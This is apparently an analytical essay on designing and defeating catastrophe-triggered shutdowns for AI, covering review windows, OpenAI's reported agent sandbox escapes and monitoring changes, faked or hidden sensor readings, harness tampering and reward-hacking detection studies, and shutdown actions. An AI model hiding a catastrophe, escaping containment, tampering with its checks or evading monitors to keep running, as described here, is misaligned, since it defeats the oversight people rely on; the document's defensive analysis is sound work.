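An operator can combine automatic detection with human review by giving people a fixed time to reject an alarm. If nobody rules it false in that time, the AI pauses. This default matters because reviewers often won't know whether an alarm is real, and in those cases the AI will still pause.

Good review can prevent most false trips, but it can also cause more missed catastrophes. Suppose the 2-of-3 system with 5 per cent shared false alarms has reviewers who clear 90 per cent of false alarms in time but also wrongly clear 5 per cent of real ones. The share of true trips would rise from 16 to about 65 per cent, but the share of catastrophes missed would rise from 0.03 to about 5 per cent, and reviewers would cause far more of those misses than the sensors. An operator who thinks a missed catastrophe is thousands of times worse than a needless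 pause may reasonably prefer no review.

The 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach works this way. It covers the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour, and OpenAI says the half hour starts when the page goes out. In its longer technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that it expects staff to determine "conclusively" that the alert is false, and that it aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the monitor surfacing a problem. If notification and review each took the full half hour, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor detected the problem.

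The technical report also explains why a default was needed. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted staff to unusual scanning of the research network. Responders correctly connected it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new rule, the test should have paused if the alert counted as severe enough, because nobody could have called it a false positive.

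At first, the 30-minute window was an instruction to staff, and no mechanism stopped the machines automatically. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported in early September that engineers were still developing the automatic shutdown.

The procedure failed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the restrictions on DNS, the Internet's address-lookup system.

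Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the activity after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued until staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, five times the length of the review window. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff apparently assumed that because the run had not stopped automatically, it did not need to be stopped. An operator who adds an automatic stop therefore has to tell reviewers what to do if it fails.

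Other alerts failed at an earlier stage. Mediafax reports that the monitor did not give all similar cases the expected severity. In some cases, an agent's requests had reached outside services, but its failure to find the information it was looking for was treated as evidence that it had not got out. A catastrophe trigger could fail in the same way if reviewers cleared an alarm because the worst outcome had not yet happened.

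### OpenAI's later changes

OpenAI has since automated more of the process. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An AI reviewer and then an investigative agent examine the flagged cases more closely. Because the probes are so sensitive, OpenAI sends activity from its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and from internal use of its coding tool Codex straight to the AI reviewer.

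Screening in stages reduces false alarms, but each stage can also discard a real one. If three stages each kept 95 per cent of real cases, independently, about 14 per cent would be lost before reaching a person. OpenAI partly guards against this by sending for further review a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first layer does not flag. This helps more with behaviour that recurs than with a single catastrophe. If the first-layer probes missed the same problem 20 times, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one case went to review, compared with 5 per cent for a catastrophe that happened once.

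OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because OpenAI had already used its investigation of the incident to improve detection of that behaviour. A new kind of escape might take longer to detect.

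On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once someone stops a job, these checks fail and the model produces no more output for it. The rest of the job's program may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold a critical safety control.

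OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but the decision itself may take much longer. In the September incident, 35 seconds would have been a tiny part of the two and a half hours. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor can now order a stop itself, which may be the more important change. This is close to the autonomous shutdown OpenAI set as its goal in August, although it is triggered by the AI's behaviour and does not detect deaths.

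Control Room also stops work by default, so if the service breaks down, the software blocks every request until the service recovers. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models at launch and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. A fault in Control Room could therefore halt many jobs at once, which is a common-cause false trip that OpenAI has deliberately accepted. The disruption is probably tolerable for research jobs that can resume later, but it would be more serious for a model that ran a hospital or a power grid.

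CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so outsiders cannot yet calculate what share of the stops were justified.

### When the reviewers are among the dead

A catastrophe that sets off the sensors may also kill the people who review the alarms. If the AI pauses unless reviewers reject the alarm within a time limit, it will still pause if they die, but a rule that requires them to confirm the alarm first would leave it running. If half of all qualifying catastrophes killed the reviewers or cut them off, the confirmation rule would miss at least half of those catastrophes, however good the sensors were.

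OpenAI's 30-minute rule, as first written, lay between these two defaults. Its policy favoured a pause, but living staff had to carry it out, so the agents would have kept running if everyone on call had died. The technical report shows that OpenAI was already working on this gap with a combined tripwire and dead man's switch, a system to terminate evaluations if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time.

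Silence from reviewers can also be evidence that an alarm is real. Suppose they fail to respond to 5 per cent of false alarms, because of illness or a lost phone, but to 50 per cent of real ones. If an alarm has a 16 per cent chance of being true before review, silence raises that chance to about 66 per cent. But if false alarms came from network outages that also cut off the reviewers half the time, the chance would stay at 16 per cent. The operator should therefore reach reviewers over a different network from the one that carries the sensor readings.

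If only some of the reviewers die, the outcome depends on how many people it takes to reject an alarm. If one is enough, a single badly informed survivor could keep the AI running. Requiring five of nine would prevent that, but more false alarms would end in a pause because five people would have to respond before the deadline. Rejections should also expire, so that if the sensors still indicate mass death the next day, the operator can require a new decision from the reviewers who are still alive.

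## Faking a catastrophe and hiding one

Sensors can fail by accident, but an attacker can also mislead them deliberately, either to fake a catastrophe or to hide one. An outsider might fake a catastrophe to force a shutdown. A hostile government could do this as sabotage, a criminal could threaten to do it unless the operator paid, and a rival company could do it to win customers during the outage. An AI might hide a real catastrophe to keep running, and its operator might do the same to avoid losing revenue.

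Someone who fakes a catastrophe has to fool the system only until it acts, and if the action is a self-destruct, one success does permanent damage. Hiding a catastrophe means keeping up the deception for as long as the deaths could still fire the trigger, which may not be long. If a program only ever counts deaths from the latest 30 days, an attacker can hold back the records until the deaths are more than 30 days old, and they will never be counted. The operator can prevent this by having the program recalculate the totals for earlier periods whenever late records arrive.

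### Why no threshold stops both

Suppose a trigger fires when its sensors register more than T excess deaths within 30 days. To fire it on an ordinary day, an attacker has to add more than T false deaths to the readings. To block it after a catastrophe that has killed D people, an attacker has to remove at least D − T deaths from the readings.

If a catastrophe kills three million people and the operator's threshold is one million deaths, an attacker has to hide at least two million deaths (two thirds of the total) to prevent a shutdown. If the operator lowers the threshold to 100,000, the attacker has to hide 2.9 million (97 per cent). But an outsider who wants to force a shutdown then has to fake 100,000 deaths instead of a million. If effort rises in proportion to the number of deaths, lowering the threshold makes hiding this catastrophe 45 per cent harder and faking one 90 per cent easier.

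Voting between sensors involves the same conflict. Under a k-of-n rule, an attacker must control k sensors to fake an alarm and n − k + 1 to block one. With nine sensors, the numbers are as follows:

| Sensors that must agree | Sensors to control to fake an alarm | Sensors to control to block an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to ten, so changing the rule can only make one attack harder by making the other easier. Adding sensors makes both harder if the attacker has to defeat each one separately.

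An attacker who cuts the sensor cables can fake a catastrophe if the trigger treats missing readings as an alarm, or hide one if it treats them as normal. Cutting cables is usually easier than forging data.

### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker may be able to fake a catastrophe without tampering with the sensors. Cutting a city's power stops its trains and darkens its streets, and the sensors correctly detect both changes. The error is in the rule that treats them as evidence of mass death. A killer can also hide a catastrophe by removing physical evidence, as in El Fasher, where many of the suspected bodies were no longer visible to satellites within a month.

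The sensor is often the easiest target, because it may stand unguarded outdoors. On 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that anywhere else in Paris. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an anonymous user of Polymarket, a betting site, won $21,398 on the day's highest temperature, and that meteorologists concluded the rise could not be natural. According to DL News, another user had bet $735 on the temperature for 6 April and won nearly $14,000. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service inspected the station and complained to the airport police of tampering with an automated data system. That spring, the tampering was still only suspected. If it did happen, somebody corrupted a public instrument for a few tens of thousands of dollars,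 and halting a major AI could be worth far more to a competitor.

Two Colorado farmers pleaded guilty after faking a drought between July 2016 and June 2017 to collect on insurance that paid out when less rain fell than usual. They covered some rain gauges with farm equipment and damaged others, which created false records of low rainfall. They agreed to pay over $6.5 million and received prison terms of two and six months, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). A catastrophe trigger that fires when activity drops is open to the same method, because an attacker who can block its instruments can hide the evidence of normal conditions and doesn't need to fabricate reports of deaths.

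An attacker can forge a message on the data link without going near a sensor. In April 2017, somebody set off all 156 outdoor emergency sirens in Dallas, Texas. City officials said that the intruder had used a radio signal and had not broken into a computer. The sirens sounded on and off for about an hour and a half, and residents made some 4,400 calls to the emergency number, so people with real emergencies had to wait longer. The city said afterwards that it had added encryption. An attacker who wanted to hide a catastrophe could delay or replace an alarm on its way to the machines that should halt.

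Correct readings are no help if someone has altered the computer that interprets them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a mostly harmless software update with two lines that replace a system's measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. A similar edit could keep the recorded number of excess deaths at zero.

If the decision computer uses an AI to weigh reports, an attacker can also mislead it with invented evidence. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested this by leaving a fabricated dataset where AI systems doing scientific research might find it. The user's prompt did not mention the dataset, and its only support was an unsubstantiated description file. The systems retrieved fabricated data in 84 per cent of runs, and in about half of all runs their final write-up presented the false findings without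 a caveat. Some questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset while accepting the fake. Invented death figures could likewise make the decision computer detect a catastrophe that had not happened or miss one that had.

A proof-of-life signal makes people and their keys the targets of attack. If the AI needs signatures from five of nine people each day, an outsider can force a halt by cutting off five of them, or by persuading five with false reports that the AI has become dangerous. To keep the AI running after the signers have died, an attacker needs five of their keys. Bribes and threats work for both purposes and require no technical skill.

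### Watchers on an asteroid

A proposal on an online forum shows that a trigger can go wrong even when nobody can reach the sensor. Its writer suggested stationing a few astronauts on an asteroid, with no regular contact with Earth. If they saw Earth's lights go out, they would launch "gray goo" (hypothetical machines that copy themselves without limit) at the planet to stop the AI from completing its goal. The writer compared this to the nuclear deterrence that has restrained humans.

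One reply was that the AI could find out about the trigger and keep the lights on while surrounding them with paperclips, an allusion to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The astronauts would see nothing wrong, even if they were alive, alert and honest and their telescope worked. They want to know whether people are alive but can observe only light, which an AI that controls the power stations can produce without people.

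The writer then asked whether ten such mechanisms would make the defence impossible to beat, and another user objected that they might destroy the Earth by accident. Ten mechanisms that monitored ten different things would be harder to deceive than one, but if any one of them could launch the weapon, each would also add another chance of destroying the Earth by mistake.

Other proxies share the weakness to different degrees, depending on how hard it is to produce the signal without living people. Street lighting is easy to fake. A live video call with a named person used to be hard to fake, but is getting easier as AI systems become better at imitating faces and voices. A physical meeting with a doctor is still difficult to fake, but nobody can arrange one for a whole population every day.

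### Eliciting latent knowledge

The AI that keeps the lights on would presumably have the information the astronauts lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how people could get such information out of an AI. Their report, published by the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond.

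An AI operates the vault. It uses a model to predict what the camera will show for each sequence of actions it considers, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. The same footage could mean that the diamond is safe, or that a thief has taken it and someone has tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

The prediction model must somehow represent the difference, because otherwise it could not have forecast that the camera would show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a "reporter", a component that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope that its answers would stay truthful in complicated ones.

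Two quite different reporters could pass this training. A "direct translator" answers from the prediction model's information about the vault. A "human simulator" answers with whatever a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in every case that people understand, so the training does not favour the honest one. If the people who label the examples sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

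After the sensors indicate that all is well, an operator could ask an AI whether the population is really alive. If the AI's reporter were a human simulator, it would give the answer a person would infer from the sensor readings. That answer would add no evidence beyond the readings, even if the reporter had been right in every drill.

Christiano and colleagues considered adding more cameras, including cameras that watch one another. They thought independent sensors were sensible but did not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also thought it was dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it. In 2021, they hoped to make significant progress within a year.

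### What later experiments found

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the vault into short computer programs. Three measurements checked for the diamond's shine, its hardness and its mention in the vault's printed description. In one program, the thief swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and other code rewrites the other two measurements, so all three indicate a diamond. The task was to distinguish such cases from those where the diamond was really there.

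One of the better methods learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of failed tampering. This method and three others beat simple methods on the diamond programs but did not match a detector trained on the true answers. On the more realistic task of judging whether code worked correctly, none of the new methods did much better than the simple ones. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, so the study does not show how an AI would tamper if it chose its own method.

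Another approach looks for unusual patterns inside the model without trying to interpret them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. Their detectors learned from easy, correct examples, then had to flag the faulty rule in harder ones. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random faulty case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method averaged 0.94 on one model but only 0.79 on the other. It could also study unlabelled test examples in advance, which an operator who has never seen a catastrophe could not do. No detector worked on every model and task, and the researchers judged that high-stakes use would probably require further advances.

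By 2026 researchers could read some information that a model was deliberately withholding. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys. The method compares a model's internal responses to the options in a multiple-choice question. In eight models instructed to answer falsely, it identified the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, a model trained to disguise its recognition of the true answer can defeat the method, which Dingeto did not test on sensor tampering.

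An operator can also have one AI check another's work. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of other models' work and asked which of those models had cheated on their tests. The four strongest models with full results were 98 to 100 per cent accurate when the cheating involved directly changing the scoring code. But their overall accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on long tasks that involved tools, and the share of cheating they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. Hiding a catastrophe would be a long task with many tools, so the lower figures are more relevant.

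Wang and colleagues studied AI agents that rewrite the software that runs and scores them. They planted tampered edits among genuine ones, paired each tampered edit with a harmless one in the same place, and asked AI auditors to find the tampering. The two best auditors found 84 and 87 per cent of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the harmless ones. These are good results for a first screening, but if one edit in 100 were tampered, about nine in ten of the flagged edits would be harmless.

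The team then ran a cheaper auditor over published records from five systems. It flagged apparent tampering in all five, in 18 to 85 per cent of development rounds. These figures are estimates, because the auditor is imperfect and some of the flagged edits may have been innocent. In the two systems with the longest runs, edits flagged in the first ten rounds were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. An operator who lets an AI maintain the trigger's software would therefore need to check every edit before installing it.

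These experiments all used text or software, not physical sensors. If an outsider fakes a catastrophe without the AI's involvement, methods that read the AI's knowledge may also fail to reveal the deception, because the AI could be as misled as its operator.

### Defences

A digital signature on each reading shows which device's key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature protects the data link well when combined with a time stamp or a fresh challenge like the one the signers receive. This combination would probably have stopped an intruder from imitating the control signal in Dallas. But a signature does not show whether somebody tampered with the sensor or its surroundings. If somebody did interfere with the air around the thermometer in Paris, the station could have put a valid signature on the false temperature. The farmers' blocked gauges could likewise have signed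 their reports of no rain.

Comparing sensors helps with this problem. A meteorologist quoted by DL News said the jump in Paris was "absent from every neighbouring observation". Physically different sensors help more, because an attacker needs a different method to fool each one. For example, a blackout can stop the lights and trains, but it cannot add a million death certificates to a register. The operator should also treat disagreement between sensors as a warning. A simple 2-of-3 vote ignores it, so if two sensors have been fooled into reporting normal life and the third reports mass death, the trigger does not fire. But a broken sensor can also cause disagreement, so disagreement alone justifies at most a brief pause or an urgent inspection.

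Giving sensors independent owners keeps the operator from switching them all off. Under a 5-of-9 rule, an operator who controlled five sensors could block any alarm, so outsiders should own at least five. Five sensors are also enough to fake an alarm, so no single outside body should own that many. Independent ownership does little to stop trespassers. Some of the Colorado gauges belonged to a federal agency with no interest in the insurance claims, and the farmers tampered with them anyway.

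Secret sensors are useful because an attacker who has fooled every known sensor may still be caught by one they didn't know to prepare for. But they are hard to keep secret, because technicians have to install and test them and their readings have to travel over a network. An AI that manages that network might notice the traffic. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking whether the sensors work, so an operator could claim to have hidden sensors that were broken or had never existed. An independent inspector who knew the locations could reduce this problem, but would also be one more person an attacker could bribe.

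Random inspections work best against tampering that is widespread and lasts a long time. Suppose a trigger relies on 100 sensor stations and inspectors visit ten at random each month. Their chance of visiting at least one station that an attacker has tampered with is about 90 per cent if there are 20 such stations, but 10 per cent if there is only one. They also have to recognise the tampering. A false reading that lasts a single evening, like the one in Paris, will usually be over before inspectors arrive, so inspections are a better defence against hiding a catastrophe than against faking one.

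The AI must not choose which stations the inspectors visit, or learn of the choice early enough to restore normal readings. The inspectors also have to report what they saw through a channel that the AI cannot alter.

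## What happens when the trigger fires

When the trigger detects a catastrophe, the shutdown system must act on the machines that run the AI, with options ranging from slowing the AI down to destroying its hardware. The operator's choice among these determines how much harm a false alarm does and how much of the AI survives when the trigger fires correctly.

### Six actions, from mild to severe

Throttling limits how many requests the AI can process per minute. Stopping inference (running the trained model to produce output) halts the AI but leaves everything in place. Revoking credentials cancels the passwords and digital keys that let the AI use other systems, such as bank accounts or factory controls. The remaining options are to cut the power, erase the weights or destroy the hardware. The times below are rough estimates for one data centre whose shutdown equipment works.

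| Action | How fast it works | Can people undo it? | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Seconds | Yes, at once | The AI, more slowly |
| Stopping inference | Seconds to a minute | Yes, within minutes | Programs the AI has already started |
| Revoking credentials | Seconds to about an hour | Yes, but issuing new ones may take days | The AI itself, and any accounts nobody knows about |
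| Cutting power | Seconds | Yes, usually within hours or days | Nothing on site, but the stored weights survive |
| Erasing weights | Under a second to hours | Only from a backup | Any copy already loaded into a chip's memory |
| Destroying hardware | Minutes to days | No | Nothing on site |

Throttling is weak protection because a dangerous instruction can be short. An AI running at a tenth of its usual speed could still send an order to a factory. Stopping inference prevents new orders, and OpenAI's Control Room promises to do this within 35 seconds of a decision. But a program the AI wrote earlier can still run after inference stops.

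Revoking credentials is the only mild action that has effects outside the data centre, because it also blocks copies elsewhere that use the same keys. It can be slow to take effect because many services issue temporary passes, often valid for about an hour, and don't check them again before they expire.

A trigger that only disconnects the public grid may leave the AI running on the site's batteries and generators. The switch has to be between the backup supply and the servers. A switch there will also shut down any other customer's servers on the same circuit.

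The time needed to erase weights depends on how the operator stores them. Overwriting a two-terabyte file at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. If the file is encrypted, destroying the only key makes the file useless almost instantly. But a running model also keeps readable weights in the chips' memory, so the operator has to cut the power too. Destroying the hardware adds little unless somebody might recover the data or run another copy on the same chips. Using explosives or fire to do it could kill staff if the trigger fires by mistake.

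### Copies, distant sites and harm already under way

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they think it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down. They list last resorts to research, including switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Either would also deprive survivors of power or equipment.

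Copies running in other countries are hard to shut down even when their location is known. The operator can install shutdown equipment there in advance, but the host government might remove it or forbid the operator from remotely switching off computers that its hospitals use.

An AI can also leave dormant copies behind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes the danger before people lift the containment. A catastrophe trigger can contain the AI, but investigators have to find any hidden copies.

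Shutting down the AI also doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent. A contractor who received an order by email yesterday will probably carry it out today. To cancel such orders, survivors need a record of them on a machine that the trigger doesn't erase.

Physical processes started by an AI can continue long after the trigger shuts it down. Suppose an AI releases a pathogen, deaths double every three days, and each victim dies three weeks after infection. Three weeks is seven doublings, so by the time a million people have died, about 128 million have caught a fatal infection. Halting the AI that day would save none of the other 127 million, even if nobody else became infected.

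### When self-destruct is worth its cost

Let f be the number of false trips a year, t the number of correct trips a year, C the cost of a false trip and H the harm that a correct trip averts. The trigger's net benefit per year is

tH − fC.

Suppose a needless pause costs $100 million in lost service and a needless erasure costs $10 billion because the operator has to retrain the model. For the three-sensor system with 5 per cent shared false alarms, f is about 0.00515 and t is about 0.001. False trips would then cost about $0.5 million a year if the trigger pauses the model and $52 million if it erases it.

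Self-destruct is the better choice only if it averts more than (f ÷ t) × $9.9 billion, or about $51 billion, of extra harm in each real catastrophe. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, that equals about 5,100 lives.

A catastrophe that has already killed a million people could easily justify erasing the model rather than pausing it. If a pause had a 1 per cent chance of failing, and failure would kill another million people, an erasure that prevented the failure would save 10,000 lives on average. But false trips can also kill people. If hospitals relied on the model and its permanent loss led to 2,000 deaths, each needless erasure would cost another $20 billion. Erasure would then have to save about 15,000 more lives than a pause, so saving 10,000 would no longer be enough.

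The calculation also assumes that erasure works where a pause fails. If a copy exists beyond the trigger's reach, both fail. If no such copy exists and the AI cannot operate the power switches, a pause will probably hold. Erasure therefore has a real advantage only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the AI or an accomplice could restart the paused model but couldn't get another copy.

An operator can reduce the cost by pausing the AI immediately and erasing the weights 30 days later unless people cancel the erasure. If they cancel it after 99 per cent of false trips, the extra harm that erasure must avert falls from $51 billion to about $0.5 billion on the original figures. However, the delay also gives anyone who wants to restart the AI 30 days to try.

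A false trip can be irreversible. In May 2017, safety officials terminated the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket four minutes after lift-off because ground equipment had lost contact with it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), the company found that the rocket had been on course for orbit and that a contractor's misconfigured equipment had caused the data loss. The officials had followed standard procedure, which is understandable because they could not pause the rocket in mid-air, and a rocket they could not track might have fallen on people. Operators can usually pause an AI, so they have less reason to accept irreversible mistakes.

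### Evidence and recovery

Erasing the weights destroys much of the evidence about the catastrophe. Logs record what the AI did, but investigators need the weights to run the model again on the same inputs, change one detail at a time and examine its internal activity. These tests could help them learn whether the model caused the deaths and whether similar models have the same fault. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights would protect this evidence only after an order is issued.

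Cutting power destroys some evidence because it clears the working memory that holds what the AI was processing. If a few minutes' delay is acceptable, the operator can stop inference, copy that memory to a separate drive and then cut the power.

Survivors may also want to restore the AI. If an earthquake or a natural epidemic fired the trigger, the model could help plan food deliveries or design a vaccine. If the AI caused the deaths, few people would trust it with such work, but survivors might still want to question it under strict isolation. An offline encrypted backup, with its key split among several people, would make both uses possible. However, a thief who obtained enough parts of the key could also restore the model, so a backup removes some of the finality that makes self-destruct attractive.

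### Starship's delayed destruction

A trigger can fire correctly and the shutdown can still fail. SpaceX launched its first full Starship rocket from Texas on 20 April 2023. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), wrote in a letter that the rocket left its expected path and its automatic safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay.

O'Callaghan reports in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the rocket tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds. SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the explosives took far too long to rupture the fuel tanks and the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord. He thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped break up the rocket. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody.

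A human safety officer typically takes three to five seconds to decide on a destruct command, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. Automation therefore saved a few seconds on the decision, but the weak explosives delayed destruction by 40 seconds.

A monitor that checked only the detonators would have recorded a success. An AI shutdown can go wrong in the same way if the servers acknowledge the command but keep running. The operator should check separately that they have stopped, for instance with a meter that shows whether they are still drawing power. If they are, the trigger can move from stopping inference to cutting the power. It shouldn't go on to erase the weights automatically, because a broken meter could then destroy a model that was only meant to be paused.

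### Harm from the shutdown itself

If the trigger fires during a disaster that kills a million people, the shutdown could stop services that others need to survive. The AI might be dispatching ambulances, running water pumps or allocating hospital beds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that institutions that rely on the same model may fail together, so the disruption could be very wide.

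Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe and that losing power could affect life-support equipment. He recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

Fear of damage can prevent a shutdown. In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a destruct system but that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. An automatic trigger removes this hesitation during a disaster, but people may still hesitate to install one.

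The operator can reduce the harm from a halt by giving essential services a simpler backup that works without the AI. Exempting those services from the halt would be easier, but it would leave the AI running where it controls water or power.

### The valves at Fukushima

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had an isolation condenser, which cooled the reactor by running its steam through pipes in a tank of water, where the steam condensed and flowed back. A burst pipe would have released radioactive steam, so a detection circuit would close the valves on these pipes if it detected a burst. The circuit also closed the valves if it lost power.

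In *IV. Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (Japan's Cabinet Secretariat), the Japanese government's inquiry describes what probably happened on 11 March 2011. A tsunami flooded the power supplies, the circuit lost its current, and the valves began to close although the pipes were probably intact. Closing took 20 to 30 seconds, and some valves seem to have lost power partway and stayed slightly open. The Science Council of Japan (2017) likewise estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser stopped working.

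The automatic closure was only part of the problem. Operators had been opening and closing one valve by hand to control the pressure, and it was probably shut when the power failed. They opened the outer valves at about 18:18, but the inner ones were probably still almost closed, so little steam could get through. Seven months later the condenser's tank was still about 65 per cent full, compared with a normal level of about 80 per cent, which shows that the condenser had done little cooling.

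The indicator lamps were dark, and at first neither the operators nor the emergency centres realised that the fail-safe might have closed the valves. At about 17:15 engineers calculated that the falling water would expose the fuel within an hour, but they still did not conclude that the condenser had stopped. The automatic closing signal stayed active until somebody pressed a reset button.

Closing the valves was safe if a pipe had burst but dangerous if the reactor needed cooling. An AI that stops by default when it loses a signal creates the same problem if it controls something that must keep running. The trigger should at least have a battery-powered display that shows when and why it fired.

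### The Iberian blackout

The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows how protective shutdowns can trigger one another. To avoid damage, generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. But many of them also lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, a component of the electrical flow. Power Magazine explains that each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further and set off the next.

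ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of disconnections. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected around Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces followed within a second. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Power returned fully after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

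The grid's second automatic defence cut off customers to balance the falling supply, but it could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was excess voltage. The expert panel found several interacting causes, including generators whose protection settings did not meet the rules or suit the grid's needs. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls this the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

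AI data centres could fail in a similar sequence. Suppose the operator's three sites each run at 60 per cent of capacity and one halts by mistake. If its work moves to the other two, they run at 90 per cent. If the strain makes one of them miss its regular status messages, its own trigger may halt it too. The last site then receives work equal to 180 per cent of its capacity. The operator can prevent this by refusing some of the transferred work and by testing the three triggers together.

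### China's stock-market circuit breaker

A threshold can also change people's behaviour before anything reaches it. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by more than 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if the index moved by more than 7 per cent (BOFIT, 2016).

On 4 January 2016, the first day of China's stock market circuit breaker, prices fell 5 per cent and trading paused shortly after 13:00. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that prices plunged again when trading resumed. On 7 January the breaker closed the markets less than half an hour after they opened, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

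The usual explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, which pushed prices towards the threshold faster. Economists call this the magnet effect. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts and investors say the two thresholds were too low and too close together. The regulator's spokesman said the breaker had done more harm than good but was not the main reason for the slump. Four days of trading are too few to separate the rule's effect from the fall that would have happened anyway.

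A published death threshold might cause a similar rush. As the toll approached a million, hospitals and banks might try to download their data or finish urgent work before the AI stopped. The extra demand might overload it when rescuers needed it most. Warning stages also need to be far enough apart to give users time to prepare. If deaths double every three days, a throttle set at 900,000 gives only about 11 hours' notice of a halt at a million, while one set at 100,000 gives about ten days.

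### Testing the last step

Engineers at chemical plants check that some emergency valves aren't stuck by moving them partway, which doesn't stop the flow. An AI's operator can test a shutdown in a similar way by halting a few servers while the others take over their work. The operator can then halt one whole site at a time, if the other sites have enough spare capacity.

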